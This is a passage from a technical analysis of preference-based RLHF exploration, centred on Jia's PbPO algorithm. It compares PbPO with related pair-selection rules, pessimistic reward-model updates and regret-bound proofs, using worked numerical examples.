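Suppose a policy's responses are clearer than the reference policy's on half the prompts, with difference (0, 1), and less clear on the other half, with difference (0, −1). These differences average to (0, 0), so the policy's score is zero, even though any single pair from it would score 1 when the matrix is diag(9, 1). With the same matrix, a second policy that is clearer on the first half of the prompts and copies the reference policy on the rest would have an average difference of (0, 0.5) and a score of 0.25. The algorithm would choose the second policy,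 even though the annotator would then compare two responses with the same features on half the prompts (own example).

The reference policy always scores zero against itself, but two samples from it may differ a great deal, and passive exploration depends on those differences. In Jia's experiments, a version of PbPO that samples both responses from the reference policy ends with lower accuracy than full PbPO.

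The covariance matrix does not have this problem, because the algorithm updates it with the sampled difference rather than the expected one. Jia's proof uses the fact that variation around the average can only add to the matrix, so cancellation does not invalidate the proof. However, cancellation can make the algorithm skip policies whose responses would have been informative.

### Limiting how far the enhancer can go

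Xiong and colleagues had already proposed a main policy and an enhancer with separate roles. Their main policy maximizes the reward under the best-fitting reward model, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. It has learned from all earlier rounds, so it serves the same purpose in the comparison as PbPO's reference policy. Their guarantees, like Jia's, cover only the main policy.

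Their exact rule differs from PbPO's in two ways. It calculates the norm of the expected feature difference for each prompt, then adds these norms over the m prompts in the batch. A policy that is clearer on some prompts and less clear on others therefore scores highly, but opposite differences between several responses to the same prompt can still cancel.

The rule also limits the enhancer's distance from the main policy. With β for the strength of the KL penalty, as before, and b for a constant from the theory, an eligible enhancer must satisfy

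β × (sum over prompts of its KL divergence from the main policy) ≤ b × (sum over prompts of the norm of its expected feature difference).

The main policy always qualifies, because both sides of the condition are zero for it. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best policy for the penalized objective also qualifies in every round.

Suppose β = 0.1, b = 1 and the norm is 0.5 on every prompt. The enhancer can then be up to 5 nats from the main policy. When more comparisons reduce the norm to 0.05, the limit falls to 0.5 nats (own calculation), so the enhancer has to move closer to the main policy as uncertainty shrinks. PbPO's formula restricts the enhancer only through the choice of Π. If Π includes policies that write nonsense with very unusual features, one of them may well score highest.

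When an existing dataset already covers the best policy well, Xiong and colleagues leave out the search and sample the second response from a fixed policy, usually the starting model. When it does not, they face the difficulty that a neural network's uncertainty has no closed formula. They list several practical substitutes:

- Anthropic, in early work on Claude, compared responses from versions of a model saved at different points in training.
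- Meta, for Llama 2, also changed the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens.
- In best-of-n sampling, a developer samples n responses from the main policy, ranks them with a reward model and uses the top one as the enhancer's response. Xiong and colleagues used n = 8 in their larger experiment.

None of these calculates which directions the earlier comparisons have left uncovered. Best-of-n sampling keeps the enhancer close to the main policy, with a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 nats for n = 8. But it is unlikely to produce responses that the main policy almost never writes.

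Best-of-n sampling can also explore the wrong direction. Suppose accuracy and clarity are independent and normally distributed among the samples, and the reward model gives weight only to accuracy. On average, the best of eight samples is then about 1.4 standard deviations more accurate than a random sample, but no clearer. Comparing the best of the eight with the worst doubles the accuracy gap to about 2.8 standard deviations, but the average clarity gap is still zero (own calculation). Such pairs do check the responses that the reward model rates highest, where overoptimization is most likely to appear, but they are much less suited to finding out whether the reward model should have given clarity some weight.

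Disagreement between several reward models would be closer to the exact rule. Xiong and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Coste and colleagues that trains five reward models and lowers a response's reward when the models' scores for it vary. A developer could instead measure how much the five models' estimates of the difference in reward between two responses vary, and send the pairs with the most variation to annotators.

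### Planning every comparison before the first label

If labels do not affect the score, a developer can choose all the pairs before collecting any labels. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) does this with an algorithm called REGIME.

In each of N planning steps, REGIME chooses both policies to compare, picking the two whose average features are farthest apart under the inverse covariance matrix. It then adds the outer product of their expected feature difference to the covariance matrix, as if the comparison had already taken place. After all N steps, it samples the responses and sends every pair to the annotators at once. After they label the pairs, it fits a reward model and chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward.

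When the matrix starts as the identity, the three candidate differences from the earlier example all score 1. If REGIME breaks ties in favour of accuracy, it alternates between accuracy and clarity without using any labels, and after 16 steps the matrix is diag(9, 9) (own calculation).

PbPO can't select pairs this far ahead because each reference policy depends on the labels from earlier episodes. Selecting pairs in advance lets many annotators work in parallel without waiting for a model to train. The same pairs can also be used to learn several rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as long as they are all linear in the chosen features, though each reward needs its own labels.

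Zhan and colleagues designed REGIME for settings such as robotics, where the learner may not know how its actions affect the environment. It explores the environment without human feedback, so the number of human labels it needs does not grow with the number of possible states. This benefit does not apply to text generation, where the result of adding a token is already known.

For sequence-level rewards, the number of labels needed for a gap of ε grows as κ²d²/ε² in both REGIME's guarantee and Jia's, ignoring logarithmic factors and the limit B. Neither theorem shows a gain from using labels to choose the next comparison, but both give upper bounds, so they don't rule one out.

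The practical argument for PbPO's approach is that one side of each comparison comes from the latest learned policy, so annotators see the kind of responses that training is currently producing. REGIME may instead use many labels to distinguish two bad policies if their features are far apart.

### Selecting prompts and responses from a pool

A developer may also have a large pool of prompts and responses but only enough money to label some of the pairs. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) propose a rule called APO for choosing which pairs to label in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. In each round, APO selects the prompt and two responses whose feature difference has the largest norm. It scores each pair separately, so the feature differences of different pairs can't cancel out. PbPO, by contrast, draws its prompts at random.

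APO is not reward-agnostic. Its matrix is

λI + w₁z₁z₁ᵀ + w₂z₂z₂ᵀ + …,

where the weight wₛ = σ′(zₛ · θ̂) is the slope of the logistic curve at the reward difference that the current estimate θ̂ predicts for pair s. The weight is 0.25 for a pair with equal predicted rewards and falls towards zero as the predicted rewards move apart.

In the two-feature example with λ = 1, suppose θ̂ = (0, 0). The eight accuracy comparisons then add 8 × 0.25 = 2, the matrix is diag(3, 1), and another accuracy comparison has a squared norm of 0.33. If θ̂ = (4, 0), each weight is about 0.018, the matrix is about diag(1.14, 1), and the squared norm is 0.88, close to the value of 1 for clarity (own calculation). The norm stays high because the labels on such unequal pairs provide little information. PbPO's matrix weights all comparisons equally, whatever their predicted labels. But APO weights only past pairs,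 so it can still select a new pair whose label is easy to predict.

Das and colleagues also construct a problem in which choosing prompts at random fails. It has N prompts with two possible responses each. On all but one of the prompts, the better response's feature vector minus the other's is (1, 0). On the remaining prompt, the difference is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the better response's reward is α/2 higher on every prompt.

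If the learner samples only ordinary prompts and every label favours the better response, the best-fitting weights of length at most α are (α, 0). These weights rank responses correctly on ordinary prompts, but on the unusual prompt they predict a difference of −α/2 and rank the worse response higher. Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(N − 1), where N is the number of prompts. With T labels, the learner fails in this way with probability at least 1 − 2T/N. For 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, that probability is at least 98%, and a learner that fails loses about 9.2 in reward on the unusual prompt.

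That result depends heavily on Das and colleagues' choice to measure the gap as the largest shortfall on any prompt, whereas J averages over prompts. If all 10,000 prompts are equally common, the average shortfall is only about 0.0009 (own calculation). The example is a good argument for active selection when a single rare prompt matters greatly, such as one about a medical emergency, but a much weaker one when the goal is average quality.

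APO avoids this failure. All the differences have length 1, so the first choice is a tie. After a comparison on an ordinary prompt, the unusual prompt has the largest norm, so APO selects it next. Das and colleagues prove that the largest shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. But APO can only select responses already in the pool, which may not include the best one.

### What each rule has to compute

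| Method | Searches over | Needs for each option |
|---|---|---|
| PbPO | Policies | Average features of the policy's responses |
| Xiong and colleagues, exact rule | Policies near the main policy | Average features for each prompt, and the KL divergence from the main policy |
| Zhan and colleagues | Pairs of policies | Average features of both policies |
| Das and colleagues | Pairs of responses in a pool | Features of two fixed texts |

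Only APO's search is easy to carry out in full. A pool of 10,000 prompts with eight responses each contains 280,000 pairs, and the developer calculates each response's features only once. Searching over policies is harder because nobody can list all the policies that a large language model could represent. Jia's pseudocode for the practical version of PbPO gives the search for the enhancer as a single line.

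Ordinary reinforcement learning could approximate this search. For a small change in the policy, the score changes as if each response had the reward 2Σ⁻¹v · φ(x, y), where v is the candidate's current expected difference from the reference policy. With the matrix diag(9, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), this reward gives clarity 12 times the weight of accuracy. The developer would train the enhancer on this reward and re-estimate v as the enhancer changes (own derivation).

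If the enhancer equals the reference policy, v is zero and so is every response's reward. In Jia's experiments, the initial policy and the enhancer start from the same fine-tuned model. Exact gradient steps would therefore leave the enhancer unchanged in the first episode, and the developer would have to alter it deliberately or rely on sampling noise to move it.

Token-level reward models also make the matrix much larger. With 1,000 features, the sequence-level matrix has a million entries. With 200 tokens, the token-level matrix has 200,000 rows and columns, or 40 billion entries, and takes up about 160 gigabytes at four bytes per entry (own calculation). As long as there are far fewer than 200,000 comparisons, a developer can save memory by storing the past feature differences instead of the matrix and calculating the scores from them.

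### When the features change

All of these rules assume that φ stays fixed. Jia's frozen language model meets this assumption, and Das and colleagues suggest using a pretrained model without its last layer. But frozen features may miss a quality that annotators care about. If two proofs differ by one wrong sign and have nearly identical features, their comparison receives a score close to zero, even if the annotator would strongly prefer the correct proof.

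Training the whole reward model could produce better features, but it makes the old covariance matrix unreliable. Suppose that after retraining, the eight pairs that used to differ by (1, 0) differ by (0.6, 0.8). The old matrix still gives (0, 1) a score of 1, although the correct score is now 0.43. It gives (0.8, −0.6) a score of 0.43, although the correct score is now 1 because this direction is unexplored (own example). To correct the matrix, the developer must run every stored response through the retrained model.

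Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the matrix to nonlinear reward models. They replace the features with the gradient of the reward, which measures how much the reward changes when each parameter changes slightly. For a linear reward model, this gradient is the feature vector, but for a neural network it depends on the current parameters, so the entire matrix changes whenever the model trains.

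Chen and colleagues select new pairs to maximize the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which measures coverage in the least explored direction. For diag(9, 1), this value is 1. A comparison with difference (1, 0) leaves it at 1, while (0.6, 0.8) raises it to about 1.6 and (0, 1) raises it to 2, which is the same ranking that PbPO's score gives (own calculation). They acknowledge that calculating the smallest eigenvalue of a large matrix takes a lot of computation and that the number of possible batches is enormous, so they suggest adding one pair at a time and approximating the eigenvalue.

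Without the λI term, the smallest eigenvalue stays at zero until there are at least as many comparisons as parameters. Until then, the criterion may be unable to rank the candidates.

Chen and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated running robot, using a reward model with only 84 parameters. After training on 100 comparisons, the model had 73.4% accuracy on a set of 10,000 preference labels. Adding 50 randomly selected comparisons raised accuracy to 77.4%, while adding 50 selected by their rule raised it to 96.4%. The difference is large, but they do not report how much the results varied between runs.

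The same matrix for a reward model with seven billion parameters would have about 49 billion billion entries, so a developer would have to restrict it to a small part of the network. If that part is the final layer, the matrix is valid only while the layers below it stay frozen.

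## Updating the policy against the least favourable reward model

Once the annotator has labelled the new pair, PbPO updates the policy using all the comparisons so far. The usual method is to fit one reward model and train the policy to score well on it. Jia instead keeps every reward model that explains the labels almost as well as the best one, then chooses the policy that improves most on the reference policy when scored with the least favourable of these models.

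### From labels to a set of reward models

Let Lₖ(r) be the log-likelihood of reward model r after k comparisons, the sum of log-probabilities that a maximum-likelihood fit makes as large as possible. For a linear model with weights θ, the gradient of Lₖ is the sum over past pairs of

(oₛ − σ(θ · zₛ)) zₛ.

Each label therefore moves the weights towards the features of the preferred response, and moves them further if the current weights made that label improbable. If two responses differ only in clarity, by 1, and two of three annotators prefer the clearer one, the best clarity weight w solves σ(w) = 2/3, so w is about 0.69. If all three prefer it, the likelihood keeps rising with w, so the best w is the largest that the limit B on the weights allows.

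The confidence set is

𝓡ₖ = all reward models r in the class with Lₖ(r) ≥ (highest Lₖ in the class) − ζₖ,

where the slack ζₖ sets how much worse than the best fit a model may be. The new policy is

πᵏ = the policy π in Π with the largest value of min over r in 𝓡ₖ of [J(π, r) − J(πᵏ⁻¹, r)].

Zhan and colleagues use the same set and the same kind of objective in their offline algorithm, where the dataset and reference are fixed. In PbPO, the dataset and reference change in every episode.

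### When the worst case and the best fit disagree

Suppose there are only two candidate reward models. Both give accuracy a weight of 1, but the first gives clarity a weight of 0.7 and the second −0.5. Many comparisons have tested accuracy, and the two models fit those comparisons equally well. Only three have tested clarity, and the clearer response won two of them. The first model's log-likelihood on these three labels is −1.91 and the second's is −2.42. With a slack of 1, both models stay in the set.

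The table shows how much each policy improves on the reference policy under each reward model. The accurate policy improves accuracy by 0.4, and the clear policy improves clarity by 1 (own example).

| Policy | Best-fitting model | Other surviving model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clear | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who relied on the best-fitting model would choose the clear policy, while PbPO chooses the accurate one. PbPO's choice gives up 0.3 if the first model is correct and avoids a loss of 0.9 if the second is. With 30 clarity labels in the same proportion, the second model would trail the first by 5.1 and drop out of the set, so PbPO would choose the clear policy too.

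Using the best-fitting reward model is risky because the policy is chosen to score well on it. Xiong and colleagues point out that the reward model's error and the policy trained on it both depend on the same dataset, which makes the error on that policy's responses hard to control. If ten responses have equal true rewards, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 on average (own calculation). A reward estimate that is reliably a lower bound removes this problem because it doesn't overrate any policy's responses.

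### Why the objective subtracts the reference policy's value

Comparisons give no information about the level of rewards, so the confidence set limits only reward differences. Zhan and colleagues say this is why they subtract the value of a reference policy. If an algorithm maximized the worst-case value of J(π, r) alone, its result could depend on an arbitrary constant added to the rewards.

Suppose the reference policy in the example has a value of 0 under both models, and the set also contains a copy of the first model with every reward lowered by 2. The copy fits every label as well as the original does. Under the copy, the clear policy has a value of −1.3 and the accurate one −1.6. These are now their worst cases, so the clear policy wins. Subtracting the reference policy's value, which is −2 under the copy, restores 0.7 and 0.4, and the accurate policy wins again (own example).

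The subtraction also gives the algorithm a safe option, because the reference policy's improvement over itself is zero under every reward model. The best worst-case improvement is therefore never negative, so if the true reward is in the set, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. Jia proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true reward is in the set in every episode. The policy's true value then never falls from one episode to the next, which rules out the steadily worsening policies that a regret bound alone allows. The last policy's gap is at most the average gap, so a developer can keep the last policy instead of looking for Jia's unidentified episode k₀ (own argument). This holds only if the algorithm solves each episode's problem exactly.

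Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this approach relative pessimism, as opposed to absolute pessimism about a policy's own value. They used observed rewards instead of comparisons, and wanted a policy no worse than the one that collected the data, even if the developer set the degree of pessimism badly. On one simulated control task, their method beat the data-collecting policy for pessimism settings between 0.01 and 10, while absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range.

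### Is this step exploration?

A larger slack discourages exploration, although Jia argues that it encourages it and labels this half of the episode "reward-aware exploration" and exploitation. A larger slack admits more reward models, and the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. Policies whose responses the labels have not tested lose the most, while the reference policy stays at zero, so more slack makes the reference policy more attractive. An optimistic rule would replace the minimum with a maximum, and in the example it would choose the clear policy because clarity might be valuable.

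The slack that the theorem requires, of order d log(Bk/δ), is large enough for this to matter. If the unspecified constant is 1 and there are 1,000 features, with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the reward model that gives every response a reward of zero stays in the set for at least the first 23,000 comparisons. It assigns probability 0.5 to every label, and no model in the class can assign more than σ(2), or about 0.88, so its log-likelihood is at most 0.57 per label below that of the best fit. While it stays in the set, no policy has a worst-case improvement above zero, so returning the reference policy unchanged is always a correct solution (own calculation).

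With passive exploration, the policy could stay unchanged indefinitely, because every new pair would come from that same policy. PbPO avoids this because the enhancer keeps producing comparisons in untested directions.

Pessimism and exploration can work together because they apply to different policies. The pessimistic step can miss a good policy only if some reward model still in the set underestimates that policy's advantage over the reference. In the example, if the first model is correct, the second underestimates the clear policy's advantage by 1.2, which is why PbPO does not choose that policy. The enhancer chooses comparisons that remove such models from the set, and the regret proof measures how quickly this happens.

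The update does affect exploration indirectly, because the policy it produces becomes the next reference policy and generates one response in the next comparison. But Jia's experiment without "reward-aware exploration" replaces the min-max step with ordinary reward fitting followed by policy training, so it tests whether pessimism helps and does not isolate any effect on exploration.

Other methods also separate the two roles but restrict exploration more. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the final policy is pessimistic, and the two policies that generate the comparisons are the more exploratory of those that are near-optimal under some plausible reward. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* likewise seeks uncertainty only among policies that its recorded behaviour supports.

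### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Zhan and colleagues describe the exact max-min step as computationally hard in general, and suggest turning the constraint into a penalty. Jia does this for PbPO. He calls the penalty weight β, which is written βᵣ here because it has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. Dropping the episode index, the practical objective has two parts:

- the policy π maximizes J(π, r_π) − J(π_ref, r_π), where π_ref is the reference policy, and
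- r_π is the reward model that minimizes J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r) − βᵣ L(r).

This is a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, and the follower is a reward model chosen to score the policy low while still fitting the labels.

With weight βᵣ, the follower accepts a loss of up to 1/βᵣ in log-likelihood for each unit by which it can lower the policy's improvement. For βᵣ = 0.04, one of the values Jia tested, that is 25. In the example, the follower answers the clear policy with the second model as long as βᵣ is below 2.3. With 30 clarity labels instead of three, the threshold falls to 0.23, because L sums over all labels and the second model's poor fit counts for more (own calculation). If βᵣ = 0, the labels have no effect. With linear rewards, the follower can then make any policy look worse than the reference unless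 their average features are the same, so there is no reason to change the policy.

A fixed βᵣ is not equivalent to a fixed slack, because the weight that would reproduce the constraint exactly depends on the policy and the dataset, and would have to change during training.

The penalty also weakens the guarantee of improvement. Cheng and colleagues prove that their leader's solution is no worse than the data-collecting policy for any non-negative weight, but their penalty is zero for the true value function and is calculated on the full data distribution. On a finite set of preference labels, the best-fitting reward model has at least as high a likelihood as the true one, so the follower may choose a model that fits better than the true one and overestimates the policy's value. The exact solution of Jia's game can therefore be worse than the reference policy by up to βᵣ times the difference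 in log-likelihood between the best-fitting model and the true one. With many labels, that difference is typically about d/2, where d is the number of features. For 1,000 features and βᵣ = 0.04, the limit is 20, which guarantees nothing if rewards lie between −1 and 1 (own derivation).

### Gradient steps for both players

The practical algorithm does not solve the game exactly either. In each episode, it repeats two operations T_out times:

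1. It takes one gradient step that raises J(π, r̂), with the current reward model r̂ held fixed.
2. It takes T_in gradient steps on r̂, which lower the policy's improvement over the reference minus βᵣ L(r̂).

The first operation leaves out part of the leader's problem. Changing the policy also changes the follower's response, and a step that holds r̂ fixed ignores this. If the follower has fully adapted and has a single best response, the step is in fact the exact gradient of a different objective, the minimum over r of

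J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r) − βᵣ L(r).

Here the policy's objective includes the likelihood term (own derivation). *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) starts from an objective of this form plus a KL penalty.

The two objectives can select different policies. In the example with three clarity labels and βᵣ = 2, the follower responds to the clear policy by choosing the second model. Jia's written objective then scores the clear policy at −0.5, below the accurate one. The combined objective also includes the second model's poor fit, which brings the clear policy's score to 4.34, against 4.22 for the accurate one, so it selects the clear policy. The objectives select different policies for any βᵣ between about 1.8 and 2.3 (own calculation, leaving out the accuracy labels, which add the same amount to both scores).

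The method also depends on the follower, the reward model, adapting quickly enough to changes in the policy. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends a follower that learns very quickly and a leader that learns slowly. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) similarly treats repeated RLHF as an approximate Stackelberg game when, for example, the developer trains the reward model close to convergence between policy updates. In PbPO, how well the reward model adapts depends on T_in and the learning rates, but Jia gives no values for them. With too few inner steps, the policy trains against a reward model that is not yet pessimistic about the policy's latest responses.

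Too many inner steps can also cause trouble. The theory limits the weights to length B, but the practical algorithm doesn't enforce this limit. If no comparison has tested clarity, lowering the clarity weight never reduces the likelihood. Each inner step can then lower that weight further against a clearer policy, so how pessimistic the reward model becomes depends on when the developer stops (own argument).

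| | Theoretical version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Exact maximum over Π | Gradient steps |
| Reward model | Exact minimum over the confidence set | Gradient steps on a penalized objective |
| Control of pessimism | Slack ζₖ, with the true reward in the set with probability at least 1 − δ | Fixed weight βᵣ, with no stated probability |
| Reward class | Linear, with bounded weights that can express the true reward | Neural networks allowed; a linear layer on a frozen model in the experiments |
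| Comparisons per episode | 1 | 32 |

The regret theorems cover only the theoretical version. Jia does not prove that the gradient steps converge, that any point they converge to solves the game, or that the resulting policies have low regret. Alternating steps can circle a solution, because the policy's improvement is linear in the reward weights and linear in the response probabilities. The likelihood term dampens these cycles only in directions that the comparisons have tested.

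Cheng and colleagues narrow the same gap by stating what the policy optimizer has to achieve. Their theoretical algorithm assumes that the optimizer's average shortfall against the changing critics vanishes, and it returns a policy chosen at random from all those it has produced. Their neural-network version approximates this by updating the critic quickly and the policy slowly. For preference data, the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes STA-RLHF, which searches for a Stackelberg solution by nested optimization, and SPAC, which updates both players on a single timescale. It also lists SGPO, whose regret guarantees hold as long as the shift in the data distribution stays within a bound.

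## The regret bound for sequence-level reward models

For the theoretical version of PbPO, Jia proves that regret grows no faster than about √K when the reward model scores whole responses. His Theorem 1 relies on the assumptions introduced earlier: annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, and some weight vector θ⋆ of length at most B reproduces the true reward exactly from feature vectors of length at most 1. The algorithm must also solve both of its optimization problems exactly, with a slack ζₖ of order d log(Bk/δ). With probability at least 1 − 3δ,

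Regret(K) ≤ c₁ γ B κ d √K log(BK/δ), where γ = √(log(1 + 4K / (c₂ d² log(K/δ)))).

Jia does not give values for the constants c₁ and c₂. The factor γ has little effect on the bound. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and c₂ = 1, it rises from 1.9 at 10,000 episodes to 2.8 at a million (own calculation). Without logarithms and B, the bound is κd√K. Apart from κ, this is the usual order for linear bandits, in which the learner sees a noisy reward instead of a comparison.

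The proof bounds each episode's gap by the product of two factors. One measures how wrong a reward model in the confidence set can still be, and the other measures how poorly past comparisons cover the best policy.

### Keeping the true reward in the confidence set

The first step shows that the true reward r⋆ is in every confidence set 𝓡ₖ with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a fixed reward model r, the ratio of the probability r gives the observed labels to their probability under the true model r⋆ has an expected value of 1. For example, if the true probability of preferring the first response is 0.7 and r predicts 0.6, the expected ratio for a single label is 0.7 × (0.6/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.4/0.3) = 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the log-likelihood of r exceeds that of r⋆ by at most log(1/δ), which is about 3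 for δ = 0.05.

The learner picks the best-fitting model after seeing the labels, so Jia covers the whole class with at most (1 + 4Bk)ᵈ representative models, chosen so that every model in the class is close to one of them. Jia then divides the permitted failure probability among these representatives, which adds d log(1 + 4Bk) to the margin. The failure probability is also divided among the episodes. Episode k gets a share of 6δ/(π²k²), and these shares add up to at most δ.

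With d = 10, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and k = 10,000, the representatives add about 106 to the slack and the failure probability adds about 22, for a total of 128 (own calculation, leaving out the unspecified constant). Most of the slack therefore comes from having ten weights to fit.

### Reducing regret to an error about the best policy

Write I(π, r) = J(π, r) − J(πᵏ⁻¹, r) for a policy's improvement on the reference policy under reward model r. Let r̃ be the model in 𝓡ₖ that is least favourable to the best policy π⋆, and θ̃ its weights. Then:

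1. The true improvement I(πᵏ, r⋆) is at least the worst-case improvement of πᵏ, because r⋆ is in the set.
2. The worst-case improvement of πᵏ is at least that of π⋆, because the algorithm picked the policy with the highest worst case.
3. The worst-case improvement of π⋆ is I(π⋆, r̃), by the definition of r̃.

The gap in episode k is I(π⋆, r⋆) − I(πᵏ, r⋆), so it is at most

I(π⋆, r⋆) − I(π⋆, r̃) = (θ⋆ − θ̃) · vₖ,

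where vₖ is the average feature difference between the best policy's responses and the reference policy's. The new policy πᵏ no longer appears. It is enough to know how badly r̃ misjudges the best policy.

In the earlier example with two reward models, this limit is 1.2 if the first model is correct, while the policy PbPO picks has a gap of 0.3.

If the slack were zero, the set would normally contain only the best-fitting model, and the first inequality could fail. Yet the √K rate would survive. Suppose the algorithm simply maximized the value under the best-fitting weights θ̂, and let e = θ⋆ − θ̂. The gap would then be at most

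e · v(π⋆) − e · v(πᵏ).

A second term now covers the error about the new policy, πᵏ. Both πᵏ and π⋆ belong to Π, so the uncertainty about the enhancer is at least as large as the uncertainty about either of them. The remaining steps therefore limit both terms in the same way, and the bound at most doubles (own argument).

Regret would therefore grow as √K even without the min-max step. The step reduces the bound by a factor of 2 and ensures that the policy never gets worse from one episode to the next. In Jia's experiments, replacing it with ordinary reward fitting lowered accuracy considerably. The regret bound does not explain such a large drop, which may come from the approximate optimization or from how neural networks generalize.

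### Separating the error from the uncertainty

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality splits the remaining error into two factors. Let e = θ⋆ − θ̃, and let Σ̄ₖ be the covariance matrix with each sampled outer product replaced by its average over the prompts and responses that could have come up. Then

e · vₖ ≤ √(e · Σ̄ₖe) × √(vₖ · Σ̄ₖ⁻¹vₖ).

The first factor is the parameter error, weighted by how often comparisons have tested each direction. The second is the uncertainty about the best policy, which is the square root of the score that PbPO uses to choose its enhancer.

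The weighting matters because some weights may stay badly estimated for a long time. In the two-feature example, the matrix is diag(9, 1). If the accuracy weight is wrong by 0.1 and the clarity weight by 0.3, each contributes 0.09 to e · Σ̄ₖe. If the best policy differs from the reference by 1 in accuracy alone, the inequality limits the resulting error to 0.14, and the actual error is 0.1. Using ordinary lengths instead would give a limit of 0.32, because the error in the clarity weight would count in full (own example).

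A second application of the inequality, this time across episodes, gives

Regret(K) ≤ √(sum of e · Σ̄ₖe) × √(sum of vₖ · Σ̄ₖ⁻¹vₖ).

Jia handles episodes with uncertainty above 1 separately. Such episodes cannot occur when λ exceeds 4, because a feature difference has length at most 2, so its uncertainty is at most 4/λ. The proof already requires λ of order d log(K/δ).

### Limiting the parameter error, and the origin of κ

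A reward model whose preference probabilities were far from the true ones on many comparisons would have too low a log-likelihood to be in the confidence set. With high probability, the total squared error in these probabilities is therefore at most a constant times d log(Bk/δ) for every model in the set.

If that constant makes the total at most 128 after 10,000 comparisons, the root mean square error in the preference probability is at most √(128/10,000), or about 0.11.

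Regret depends on rewards, so the proof multiplies these probability errors by κ to limit the reward errors. The slope of the logistic curve is σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), so

1/σ′(x) = 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ.

This equals 4 when two responses have equal rewards and grows with the difference between their rewards. With a sequence-level model, two rewards differ by at most 2B, so κ = 2 + e²ᴮ + e⁻²ᴮ. For B = 1, κ is about 9.5. The probability error of 0.11 in the example then allows a reward error of about 1.1, more than half the largest possible difference of 2 (own calculation).

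The total parameter error is

e · Σ̄ₖe ≤ 4B²λ + cκ²d log(Bk/δ)

for some constant c. The first term comes from λI, since two weight vectors of length at most B differ by at most 2B.

Xiong and colleagues use the same expression with B in place of 2B, which gives about 5.1 for B = 1. This is large enough for their true rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but not for every candidate model in their linear class, because some can assign two responses rewards that differ by 2.

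κ also has a more intuitive form, 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the most one-sided preference probability that the reward range allows. The table shows how quickly κ grows with p. The last column gives κ²d²/ε², the leading term in the number of labels, for ten features and an average gap of ε = 0.1 (own calculation).

| Largest preference probability | Largest reward difference | κ | Leading term in labels |
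|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 907,000 |
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 21 | 4.4 million |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 101 | 102 million |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 1,001 | 10 billion |

A probability of 0.999 is plausible if Π includes policies that write gibberish, because almost every annotator would prefer a sensible answer. The proof also applies the worst-case κ to every comparison. The true conversion factor is close to 4 when two responses have similar rewards and the candidate model also assigns them similar rewards, but the enhancer ignores rewards and may well choose pairs whose rewards differ widely. For token-level models, κ is even larger because the possible range of rewards also widens with response length.

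### Why the enhancer's uncertainty is enough

The best policy, π⋆, is unknown, so the algorithm cannot sample from it to reduce the uncertainty about it. But the uncertainty about π⋆ is never greater than the uncertainty about the enhancer, so a bound on the enhancer's uncertainty also applies to π⋆.

The algorithm calculates scores with the sampled matrix Σₖ, while the parameter error uses the averaged matrix Σ̄ₖ. Jia connects them in four steps:

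1. Switching from Σ̄ₖ to Σₖ lowers the best policy's score by a factor of at most 5/3.
2. Under Σₖ, the enhancer's score is at least as high as the best policy's.
3. Switching back to Σ̄ₖ lowers the enhancer's score by a factor of at most 3.
4. Replacing each averaged outer product in Σ̄ₖ with the outer product of the average difference can only raise the score, because it removes the variation around the average from the matrix.

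The best policy's score is therefore at most 5 times the enhancer's score under the last matrix. The theory needs such a large λ so that the first and third steps hold with high probability.

Without the enhancer, the second step fails. Suppose passive exploration only compares responses of equal clarity, while the best policy differs from the reference by 1 in clarity. Its score then stays at 1/λ in every episode. With ten features, δ = 0.05 and λ = d log(K/δ), these scores add up to about 5,900 over a million episodes, compared with at most about 780 with the enhancer (own calculation). The total without the enhancer is proportional to K/λ, so the regret bound becomes linear in K, apart from logarithms, and no longer guarantees that the average gap shrinks.

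An approximate search for the enhancer is good enough if its error has a known limit. If the search always finds a policy with at least a quarter of the maximum score, the sum of scores grows by at most a factor of 4, and the regret bound doubles (own argument). In practice, it is difficult to verify that a gradient-based search has reached even a quarter of the maximum.

### The elliptical potential lemma

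The last step is to bound the enhancer's total score with the elliptical potential lemma, a standard tool for linear bandits that *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) traces to work from 2008 and 2011.

Let V be the matrix before an episode and x the enhancer's expected feature difference. The short proof in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) starts from the identity

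det(V + xxᵀ) = det(V) × (1 + x · V⁻¹x).

The determinant of a matrix of this kind is the product of its eigenvalues. By the identity, each episode multiplies the determinant by 1 plus the enhancer's score. The sum of log(1 + score) over all episodes therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of the final determinant to the initial one. *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) states this as an exact equality.

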